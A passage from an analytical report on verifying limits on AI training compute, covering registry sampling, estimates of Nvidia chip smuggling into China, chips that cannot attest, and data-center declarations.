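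| 0.01% | 2,000 | About 30,000 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of entries that are false and hardly at all on the size of the registry. If the same share is false, 300 checks are about as likely to find a false entry among 20 million chips as among 100,000. But the same share amounts to more hidden chips in a larger registry. In a registry of 20 million, the 20,000 H100s needed for a two-year run of 10^27 FLOP are 0.1% of entries, so the verifier needs 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

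The formula assumes that every check on a false entry exposes it. If inspectors have a 50% chance of recognising a dummy server, the verifier needs twice as many checks. If the owner has a trick that works every time, such as using extracted keys to answer pings, more checks of the same kind won't help.

It also assumes that the verifier draws each entry separately from the whole registry. Inspectors would rather check many chips on each trip, but false entries are likely to be at the same site. Suppose a registry lists 100 sites with 10,000 chips each, and one of the sites is empty. One entry in 100 is false, so 300 independent checks would have a 95% chance of finding a false entry. An inspector who visits three random sites and checks 100 chips at each also makes 300 checks, but has only a 3% chance of choosing the empty site.

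The checks should also be unannounced, because an owner who learns a week ahead which chips the inspector wants to see can return them to their registered location. If the verifier pings a chip as soon as it draws the chip's entry, a distant chip has no time to return, and an inspector can visit later to check the building. A clean sample applies only to the day of the check, so the verifier would have to repeat the sampling throughout a six-month run.

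Sampling a registry cannot find a chip that nobody entered. Suppose all 20 million entries are true, but a developer also has 20,000 H100s that were never registered. The verifier checks a sample of 3,000 entries and all of them pass. It can now be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the entries are false, but it has learned nothing about the unregistered chips. Checking all 20 million entries would not reveal them either. Pings do not help, because the verifier does not know that these chips exist and has no public keys for them. Evidence of them has to come from outside the registry, for example from a gap in the production count or from smugglers who were caught.

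## Estimating from smuggling cases how many chips escape tracking

Smuggling into China is the best available measure of how many chips evade real controls. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so sellers have had to check where their chips are going, and smugglers have had reason to deceive them. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought in computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

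The world production count already includes these chips, because Nvidia sold each of them to somebody, but the record of who has them is wrong. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China. It leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. US rules generally allowed such rentals until November 2026, when the Commerce Department issued the remote-access rule listed in BIS's *News and Updates*. The estimate also leaves out chips that an owner secretly moves within one country, since that breaks no export rule.

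### Two counts of the same chips

Every smuggled chip leaves legal trade and then reaches a user in China. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips at both points, and the two estimates should roughly agree.

The diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations. Epoch AI lists 12 cases involving a total of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest involves a college student with six chips. The two largest, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power. Epoch AI lowers the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raises it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

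The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, a method Epoch AI took from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025). For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Typical values of 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each give a total of 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that dealers handle about 82% of the trade and that users arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to nearly 150,000. The full model gives more weight to the possibility of a few very large dealers. One such dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of hardware within a few months of 2025. The model's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 together is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

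Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to diversion because the indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure, because both distributions have a long upper tail and averaging draws from such distributions raises the median. Averaging also narrows the range, since a very high draw from one estimate is usually averaged with a more ordinary draw from the other. This narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. Five of the 12 cases are evidence for both estimates, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat wider than the published range.

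### How the assumed detection rate drives the result

The detection rate is the share of diverted computing power that has come to light. Dividing the known amount by this rate gives the total:

total diverted = known diversion ÷ detection rate.

If all 282,000 H100e in the known cases reached China, a detection rate of 10% implies a total of 2.8 million, while 80% implies about 350,000. Epoch AI, however, assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median accuracy of 80%. Taking the middle of each range leaves about 150,000 H100e.

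| Assumed detection rate | Total if every allegation is true | Total after the discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million H100e | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 600,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 250,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The last column simplifies Epoch AI's simulation, but its top and bottom rows are close to the study's own range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate alone can therefore account for nearly all the uncertainty in the diversion estimate.

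The study is inconsistent about this number. Its main text gives a 90% range of 10–80% with a median of 25%, while a footnote gives 10–60% with a median of 24.5%. Using the footnote's range would raise the low end of the estimate from about 190,000 to 250,000 in the simplified calculation. The worst case, which matters most to a verifier, would hardly change because both ranges start at 10%.

The evidence for either range is thin. Epoch AI drew on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than some other illegal trades, because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, and a few large discoveries can change it considerably. Without the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, the known total would have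 been about 30,000 H100e, and assuming a 25% detection rate would have given an estimate of 120,000.

Further cases have surfaced since the study. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, mentions that prosecutors charged a California man around the start of October with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. At the average price in the Supermicro case, that would buy about 17,000 H100e. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. Any of these servers that reached China by the end of 2025 belong to the part of Epoch AI's estimate that was still undetected in April.

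A verifier with serial numbers could estimate how many chips were smuggled without guessing a detection rate. Suppose investigators list 10,000 chips that left legal trade, and separately record the serial numbers of 5,000 chips on sale in China. If 1,000 chips are on both lists, the first list contains a fifth of the chips seen on sale, so it probably contains about a fifth of all smuggled chips, for a total of about 50,000. Biologists count fish the same way. The method assumes that appearing on one list does not make a chip more likely to appear on the other. Epoch AI could not use it because its sources rarely identify individual chips. For example, it does not know how many of the servers that journalists saw on sale in China came from the Supermicro scheme.

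### Supermicro and the dummy servers

Supermicro is a Californian company that builds servers containing Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, the sales manager Steven Chang and the contractor Willy Sun with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. According to the indictment, as reported by Epoch AI, Constantin and AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), the scheme worked as follows:

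1. From around October 2023, the group arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy servers from the manufacturer.
2. The company ordered far more servers than it could store or use, and brokers sent most of them on to China.
3. To fool auditors, the group doctored its paperwork and prepared dummy servers, sticking serial numbers onto them with the help of a hair dryer.
4. In December 2025, a Commerce Department officer came to inspect servers that were supposedly in storage. Sun helped to stage the dummies and made false statements to the officer.

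The sales record listed a real buyer and real servers, so it could have passed an ordinary audit. The dummy servers were meant to make the warehouse match the record. But they couldn't hide that the buyer had nowhere to put most of what it had bought. An investigator might have noticed this long before the inspection by comparing the buyer's orders with the space and power at its sites.

The amount that reached China is uncertain. The $2.5 billion covers everything sold to the Southeast Asian company, and Epoch AI converts it into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The indictment specifically places only $510 million of servers in China, all from April and May 2025, or about 29,000 H100e at the same average price. It also says that "most" of the servers went there, so Epoch AI assumes at least half did, or roughly 70,000 H100e.

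The case has produced one conviction so far. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, and Constantin reports the court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, says his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant. It says it is cooperating with the investigation and that nobody in its present top management knew what was happening.

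The charges came nearly two and a half years after the alleged scheme began. A verifier looking for missing chips in mid-2025 would probably have found no public sign of this case. The detection rate therefore depends on when the verifier looks, and is lowest for the most recent shipments.

### Megaspeed's missing GPUs

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, rents out Nvidia chips in data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. Thairath Online, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that customs data from the two countries show at least $4.6 billion of imports through November 2025, containing about 136,000 GPUs. When Nvidia catalogued the machines at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports. Epoch AI assumes that most of the missing GPUs are Blackwells, which makes them equivalent to about 111,000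 H100s.

A verifier would do the same subtraction for the whole world, and it would have the same weakness. The missing GPUs could be in China, but they could also be in storage, at a site Nvidia didn't visit, or with a lawful buyer. Across the industry, between 20% and 40% of the capacity sold by the end of 2025 had yet to start running, so a fast-growing company could have a gap this large for innocent reasons if Nvidia counted mainly installed machines. Epoch AI's assumption that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 reached China is therefore reasonable.

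Other evidence makes the innocent explanations less convincing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*, US officials noticed that Megaspeed was importing more chips than its disclosed data centers could hold. In late November 2026, Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* carried a Bloomberg report that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder.

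The server maker Gigabyte then said that a rack reportedly at the site was a licensed sample it had shipped to Malaysia in late 2025. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed how it got to China. The rack holds 72 GPUs, so it would account for very few of the missing 50,000 even if it was one of Megaspeed's. The case does show that a manufacturer's records may trace hardware only to its first destination. A chip registry would have needed to record each later move.

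Converting the total value of Megaspeed's contracts into GPUs would greatly overstate how many chips it had. Reuters reviewed internal records of about $13.3 billion in deals from 2024 and 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). That is almost three times the value of the hardware Megaspeed imported. The total includes deposits, loans and agreements for computing capacity through 2028, as well as about $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries.

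No court has found that Megaspeed smuggled chips. According to the official timeline in the Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person. The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation.

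On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which bars them from buying US technology without a license. The filing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that a diversion occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore is still investigating the company. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

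The census could settle much of the question if outsiders can check it. The firm would need to give the serial number and location of every GPU that Megaspeed imported, including any it has sold, and inspectors would need to test a random sample. A total of 136,000 without these details and tests would be weak evidence, given the dummy servers in the Supermicro case.

### Comparing customs records

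A shipment from Malaysia to China should appear as an export in Malaysia's records and as an import in China's. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes this September 2026 finding and describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

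The gap makes sense if smugglers lie only where they need to. An exporter in Malaysia who declared restricted servers bound for China would invite questions, but the importer has less reason to hide them because Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that are under US export controls. At the average price in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would represent about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

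Customs records can also disagree for ordinary reasons. Import values usually include freight and insurance and export values usually do not, although this could hardly explain a sixfold difference. A larger problem is that China records imports by country of origin. If a company assembles a server in Malaysia and lawfully ships it through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. Some of the servers may also contain no restricted chips. A verifier would therefore want to include Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong in the comparison and examine individual shipments.

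This check is valuable because it requires no assumed detection rate or count of dealers. Its result cannot be added to the other estimates, because some of the servers behind the gap may be the ones in the Supermicro case. The check also misses any chips that smugglers hid from both customs services.

Searching the records for named chips finds much less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized a shipment of 72 AI servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport (OECD, *Malaysia Seizes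 $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport*, 2026). That shipment, which the paperwork misdescribed as computer components, was worth about as much as all 50 that C4ADS found.

### How independent are the published estimates?

CNAS and ChinaTalk have also estimated how much smugglers brought into China. The CNAS estimate is for 2024 and comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who proposed the US reporting rule for chip transfers. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria extended it to 2025. Epoch AI compares the results, with 90% ranges in brackets:

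| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |

ChinaTalk's estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined is 452,000 H100e, about two thirds of Epoch AI's. The studies' estimates differ more in computing power than in number of chips because they are based on different mixes of chip models. For 2024, CNAS assumed that about 67% of the smuggled chips were Hoppers, while Epoch AI assumed 83%, with fewer of the slower A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were Blackwells, a larger share than in ChinaTalk's estimate.

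The similar chip counts are weaker support than they appear, because the studies share much of their evidence. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward. Epoch AI's resale estimate uses CNAS's ranges for the number of dealers in 2024 and for the chips each one sells. If CNAS misjudged the number of dealers, all three results would be wrong in the same direction. ChinaTalk also uses Epoch AI's method of converting chips into H100e. The most independent evidence is Epoch AI's list of diversion cases and its comparison of customs records, but neither gives a total on its own.

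CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Listings that mentioned stock averaged about 1,200 GPUs for servers and 400 for separate cards. This implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS describes the data as patchy and probably unreliable, and the total is hard to reconcile with its main estimate because dealers would have been holding almost three quarters of a year's smuggled chips unsold. Dealers may have exaggerated their stock, several may have advertised the same chips, or far more chips may have been entering China than CNAS estimated.

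### Would a stricter system lose fewer chips?

These estimates apply fairly directly to chips sold before a registry exists, because the smuggling they cover happened under the same weak controls. But a verifier should not assume that every owner lost 3%. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If none of the smuggled chips came from these five companies, smugglers took about 11% of everyone else's chips, with a range of roughly 5% to 28%. A search for missing chips should begin with resellers and young cloud companies, where the losses are probably concentrated.

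A registry and location checks would probably reduce later losses. In the two largest cases, the buyer seems to have had more chips than its data centers could hold, which a registry's operator would notice by routinely comparing purchases with capacity. Testing the key in each chip would also have exposed Supermicro's dummy servers. These two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged diversion, but the checks may stop a smaller share of all smuggling, because undiscovered smugglers may already be better at avoiding detection and smugglers would adapt to the new checks.

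Evidence from smuggling cases would be less useful for detecting a government that was hiding a training program. Smugglers have to find customers, so they post listings and talk to strangers, including journalists. A state that bought chips for its own use would need no dealers, so the resale estimate would be useless. It could also delete the import records that revealed the Malaysian gap. Detection rates for tax evasion and fraud describe people hiding from their own government, so they are a poor guide to cases where the government is helping. Epoch AI expects repeat offences to make smuggling easier to uncover, but a single large purchase would not give investigators a chain of offences to follow.

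The state would have some disadvantages too. It would have to keep its chips hidden for as long as it used them, whereas a smuggler only has to hide them until the sale. Foreign intelligence services would also look harder for a secret program than customs officers look for mislabelled servers. Weighing these factors is a matter of judgement, because there is no public case of a state hiding AI chips from an inspection system designed to find them.

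Dividing known cases by a detection rate also fails when there are no known cases, because the estimate is then zero whatever the rate. If a state has one hidden stock of 100,000 H100e and investigators have a 25% chance of discovering it, there is a 75% chance that they will find nothing and the estimate will be zero.

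## Dealing with chips that cannot attest

A verifier who has found a missing chip may still be unable to check what it did, because many AI chips cannot give an outsider a signed report. Some predate the technology and lack the necessary secret key, which nobody can add after the chip leaves the factory. Others can produce reports, but the maker does not share them with outsiders, or the owner has left the feature off and would need to switch it on.

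### Which chips offer attestation in 2026

According to Nvidia, the H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, the protected mode in which these chips attest. Among earlier chips, the V100 could check that its firmware was genuine, and the A100's generation, Ampere, had encrypted firmware and could reject revoked versions. Hopper, the H100's generation, was the first with a root of trust on the chip and the measured start-up that an attestation report describes. A reply in *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, calls Ampere's version "more of a proof-of-concept". The A100 is therefore a legacy GPU, an older chip that can still train models but has no usable attestation.

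| Chip | What the maker offers | Position of an outside verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, A800 and older | Firmware checks only | Cannot get a usable report |
| Nvidia Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin | Attestation in confidential mode | Can get one if the owner switches the mode on |
| Nvidia GeForce gaming cards | Not on Nvidia's list for confidential containers | Should assume no report |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | Secure start-up and proof that the GPU is genuine | Can identify the chip |
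| AMD MI455X (2026) | Root of trust and a protected mode | Can probably get a full report |
| Google TPUs from the sixth generation | Attestation to Google's own systems | Depends on Google |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Attestation of the server's software | Learns about the server, not the chip |
| Huawei Ascend | Root of trust, remote attestation and a protected mode | Must test each model |

The slower Hopper chips that Nvidia designed for China can attest. Nvidia lists firmware versions that enable confidential computing on the H800 and the H20. However, support can vary within a generation. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, which covers software for running confidential containers, includes the B200 but not the B300. According to Epoch AI, the B300 made up about two thirds of Blackwell sales by late 2025. A verifier should therefore check the exact model and software instead of relying on the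 generation.

Google's recent AI chips attest to Google's own servers rather than to outside verifiers. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (Google, 2025) describes a system for answering users' requests privately, in which TPUs from the sixth generation onward prove what software they are running to other Google servers before receiving any data. Google calls this attestation "internal-facing" and plans to let outside experts inspect the evidence later. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing the system, including the TPU platform. The review is useful evidence about the design, but a verifier would need to check particular chips during a particular training run.

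Amazon's version is open to customers, but it covers the software a server starts with rather than the server's AI chips. AWS (2025) announced attestation for its rented servers, "including instances with AI chips and GPUs". AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that each report contains measurements of the code the server started with, signed by the software that divides Amazon's servers into virtual machines. None of the listed entries identifies the AI chip. AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists the supported servers, including some with Ampere GPUs that have no usable attestation of their own. Trainium2 is on the list, but the first Trainium and the newer Trainium3 are not. A developer renting from Amazon could use these reports to show an auditor what software its servers started with. The reports would be much weaker evidence if Amazon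 were the prover, because Amazon's own software signs them.

Huawei (2025) describes Ascend chips that use a hardware root of trust to report their identity and security status. It is less clear how far this extends in practice. Huawei's *Feature Updates* for a recent release of its confidential-computing software lists new support for running a finished model on a single Ascend card, a far simpler task than training one across thousands of cards.

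### Chips with attestation switched off

The largest group of chips without attestation is made up of Nvidia Hoppers, not older chips. Nvidia has sold millions of Hoppers, and it describes "CC-Off", a mode in which no confidential-computing features are active, as the H100's standard operation. An H100 in that mode counts as unattested.

The owner changes the mode by sending the GPU a command and resetting it. The chip then clears its memory, sets up a hardware firewall and produces a report that the customer can check before using the GPU. The server also needs a processor that supports confidential computing, recent firmware and the right software. In Nvidia's container system, all the GPUs in a server must be in confidential mode. A third mode, meant for developers, resembles confidential mode but has the protections disabled, so the verifier should refuse it.

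Confidential computing slows the chips modestly. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* puts performance at up to 98% of that of unprotected machines. On a cluster of 20,000 H100s, a 2% loss is equivalent to losing 400 chips, or about $10 million of hardware at $25,000 each. The loss may be larger for work that moves a lot of data between the processor and the GPU, because all of that data has to be encrypted. On early H100 systems, NVIDIA measured a transfer speed of about 4 gigabytes per second between the two.

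A regulator could reasonably require owners to accept this drawback, and an owner who refused would have to explain why. But switching attestation on does not reveal what the chip did earlier. If a training run lasted from January to June and an owner enabled the mode in May, the chip could have contributed for four months without leaving a signed record, so the verifier has to treat it like an A100 for those months.

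Google's newest TPUs raise a similar problem on a larger scale than any older GPU model. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in a single quarter of 2026. If Google opened its attestation to outsiders, it would help a verifier more than scrapping every A100 would.

The number of chips without usable attestation will not necessarily shrink over time, because security flaws can make existing attestation unreliable. If someone found a flaw that exposed the keys of all H100s, millions of chips would no longer be able to attest credibly. Baker and colleagues warn that AI chips with insecure built-in features may need replacing.

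### How quickly old chips lose their share

If we set such a failure aside, legacy GPUs may be safe to ignore because they make up a small share of all capacity sold. If the total capacity sold grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old make up 1/2.5³ of it, or about 6%, and chips more than four years old make up 1/2.5⁴, or about 2.6%. With about 45 million H100e sold by the end of 2026, these shares come to roughly 2.9 million and 1.2 million H100e.

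Retirement lowers the share further. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years. If lifespans are spread evenly across that range, two thirds of chips are still working after four years, a third after five and none after six. Chips more than three years old would then make up about 4% of capacity instead of 6%. The reduction is fairly small because sales grow so fast that most of the capacity more than three years old is only slightly older than that.

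The argument depends on continued growth. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing rose from $11.3 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after, increases of 3.4-fold and 2.6-fold. In the first three quarters of the following year it was $111 billion, an annual rate only about 45% higher than the year before, although newer chips provide more computing per dollar. If growth in capacity fell to 1.5-fold a year and stayed there, chips more than three years old would eventually make up 30% of all capacity sold.

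Age is also a poor guide to whether a chip can attest. Many chips sold in 2023 were H100s, which can attest, while a Trainium3 bought in 2026 is not on Amazon's list. The number of Nvidia data-center chips that cannot attest depends mainly on how many A100s there are. The A100 dominated sales until late 2022, at an estimated $10,000 to $15,000 each. If A100s and A800s, the version made for China, brought in $8 billion of the $11.3 billion, Nvidia sold between 530,000 and 800,000 of them that year. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's speed, so these chips equal 170,000 to 250,000 H100e. Sales in earlier years and in 2023 would add to that, but the total is probably no more than 1% or 2% of the world's capacity.

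### What the A100s could still do

A small share of a very large total can still be a lot of computing. An A100 does up to 312 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, the number needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days is

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 7.78 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 103,000 A100s.

The same run would take about 32,500 H100s. The A100s sold in that one year could therefore do at least five such runs at once, no matter how many Rubins Nvidia sells.

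Power costs give an ordinary owner a reason to replace old chips, but they would hardly deter a prover who is using them secretly. Nvidia rates the A100 at up to 400 watts and the H100 at up to 700, so 103,000 A100s draw about 41 megawatts and the equivalent H100s about 23. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 90 days of electricity for the chips alone would cost $7 million with A100s and $4 million with H100s. Anyone able to assemble 100,000 GPUs in secret could afford the extra $3 million. The higher power use could hurt the prover more by making the site easier to find.

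Chip failures would not stop a prepared prover either. If 5% of A100s broke each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, someone who began with 120,000 would still have about 103,000 after three years. Epoch AI's lifespan range describes typical use, and some owners probably retire working chips because new ones earn more in the same space. When they sell those chips, the hardware moves from a large company with audited accounts to a reseller or a small cloud company, where the known smuggling cases suggest that tracking is weakest. A verifier therefore should not subtract chips from its count just because their expected lifespan has passed.

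### Fixed, rising and falling thresholds

How the verifier sets the compute threshold *T* determines whether the shrinking share or the unchanged capacity matters more. The table shows how many A100s it would take to reach *T* in 90 days if *T* starts at 10^26 FLOP in 2026.

| Year | *T* stays fixed | *T* grows 2.5-fold a year | *T* halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 103,000 | 103,000 | 103,000 |
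| 2028 | 103,000 | 640,000 | 26,000 |
| 2030 | 103,000 | 4 million | 6,400 |

A rising threshold suits a verifier who is worried about a rival overtaking everyone else, because a secret run then matters only if it is large by the standards of its day. By 2028, completing such a run in 90 days would take a year's worth of Nvidia's A100 sales, and by 2030 there would not be enough A100s in the world. Old chips therefore stop mattering in this case, provided that the verifier also limits how long a hidden run could have lasted. Over two years instead of 90 days, about 79,000 A100s would be enough to reach the 2028 threshold.

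A fixed threshold makes more sense if the concern is a particular ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, because that ability remains just as dangerous when other models become more capable. Under a fixed threshold, old chips would matter until they physically stopped working.

Better algorithms make the problem worse because developers can reach the same ability with less computing. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this may allow more actors to commit violations and make enforcement more expensive. The last column of the table assumes, again for illustration, that the computing needed for a given ability halves every year. By 2030 a verifier would then have to worry about 6,400 A100s, or 800 eight-chip servers. For a verifier concerned with abilities, the legacy stock could become more dangerous even as its share of world capacity falls towards zero.

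My own reading of the two arguments would be out of place in a treaty, but the treaty must make the choice between them explicit, because an agreement that says only "frontier training" could be read either way.

### Five ways to handle a chip without attestation

Once the verifier knows where a legacy GPU is, it can ask the owner to give the chip up, lock it away, attach monitors to it or simply keep it on a list. If the verifier doesn't know where the chip is, it has to allow for any computation the chip might have done.

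| Option | Main cost | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Scrapping or buying back | The price of the chips | Chips whose owners never come forward |
| Sealed storage | Lost use, guards and inspections | Whether the owner will break the seals and restart |
| Power and network monitors | Development, installation and trusted computers for analysis | Whether the chips did the declared work |
| Enrolment without attestation | Inspectors' time | Everything the chips did between visits |
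| A stated allowance | Nothing directly | All the work the chips could have done |

Destroying a chip in front of a witness is the only option that permanently rules out its future use. Governments could buy chips back to destroy them. At their original prices, 100,000 A100s would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion. If used ones sold for a fifth of that, buying them back would cost $200 million to $300 million, which is affordable for governments that consider hidden training a security threat. A generous price might also persuade owners to sell unregistered chips. It would not persuade a state that was keeping its A100s for a secret program, and destroying a chip provides no evidence of how it was used earlier.

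*Sealed storage.* Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, as Koopmanschap and Barten summarize it, operators would power off any hardware that inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors would continuously check that it stays off. This is easier than checking what a running chip is computing, because hardware without power cannot train a model. The owner also keeps the chips and could use them again if someone developed a good way to monitor them. However, a government could expel the inspectors and restart the machines. The inspectors would know this had happened but might not be able to stop it. Storing the GPUs in one place and their servers and network switches in another would delay a restart.

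*External monitors.* Baker and colleagues consider devices outside the chip the best way to make existing hardware verifiable. A network tap would copy the data that chips exchange so that analysts could compare it with the declared work. Analog sensors would measure a physical quantity, such as power use, to check that the declared work accounts for all of it.

A power meter can at least put an upper limit on how much computation the chips did. At its rated speed and power, an A100 does about 7.8 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. A hall of 1,000 A100s running at full power for 90 days would use 864 megawatt-hours and do at most 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the meter shows a tenth of that energy, the limit is also about a tenth, plus a margin because chips can be more efficient at lower speeds. The readings do not show whether the work was permitted, and they are useful only if the owner cannot run a cable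 that bypasses the meter.

Both kinds of device still need a lot of development. Baker and colleagues note that the strongest network taps would require redesigned hardware next to the chips, and that the sensors would need tamper-proof enclosures. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is an open question whether external methods can cover every chip that lacks built-in security. For now, monitors can show that a cluster was mostly idle more credibly than they can show what a busy cluster did.

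*Enrolment without attestation.* Registering A100s and visiting them is cheap and shows that they have not joined a hidden cluster elsewhere. But the verifier still has to assume that they could have contributed to the run from their registered site. At 40% of rated speed, 1,000 A100s could contribute about 10^24 FLOP every 90 days. Rental records would lower this figure if an independent customer confirmed using the chips for something else.

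The verifier can also accept that it will not find some old chips and state an allowance for the computing they could have done. Suppose the A100s in existence amount to 200,000 H100e and the verifier has dealt with 90% of them. The remaining 20,000 H100e could do about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of rated speed. If *T* is 10^26 FLOP, this allowance uses up more than half of it before the verifier counts any other hidden computing. If *T* is 10^25 FLOP, the allowance is six times *T*, and the verifier has to find more of the chips or abandon the claim.

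The sensible choice depends on who owns the chips. A large cloud company can enrol its A100s, open its rental records and scrap the chips in front of a witness when it replaces them. A state that has promised not to train large models could put its A100s in sealed storage, because the other side would have little reason to trust a list of them. Spending much on monitors for A100s is harder to justify, since many of the chips may wear out before the monitors are ready. However, the monitors could later cover H100s if someone broke the H100s' attestation keys.

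Gaming cards fit none of the stricter options. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis. An RTX 4090 has about a sixth of an H100's 16-bit speed, so a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take nearly 200,000 of them. Each card also has much less memory, and the connections between cards are slower. These limits make gaming cards a poor choice for the training itself, but each card can generate synthetic data on its own. No government is likely to buy back or seal millions of cards that people use for games. A verifier could watch for bulk purchases and for cards installed in data centers, and would have to cover the rest with an allowance.

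## Collecting data-center declarations and checking them

In a data-center declaration, an owner or a government formally describes its data centers and what is inside them. Unlike a chip registry, which tracks individual chips, a declaration can include facts about the building, such as the size of the power supply and the layout of the rooms. Inspectors can check these facts whether or not the chips can attest, so declarations work as well for A100s as for the newest hardware.

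### What a declaration should contain

| Item | Invented example | What inspectors can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Address, owner and operator | Land records and satellite images |
| Power | A 100-megawatt grid connection and all generators | The electricity company's records and a meter |
| Chips | 60,000 H100s, with serial numbers | A count, and the chip registry |
| Network | Links between racks, and two cables leaving the building | The cables, and the telecom company's contracts |
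| Building plans | Every room, cable duct and cooling pipe | The building |
| Planned changes | Another hall next year | Orders for chips and transformers |

The owner should also sign a statement that the list is complete, and owners with nothing to declare should say so in writing. Otherwise, an owner could leave out a building without making a false statement.

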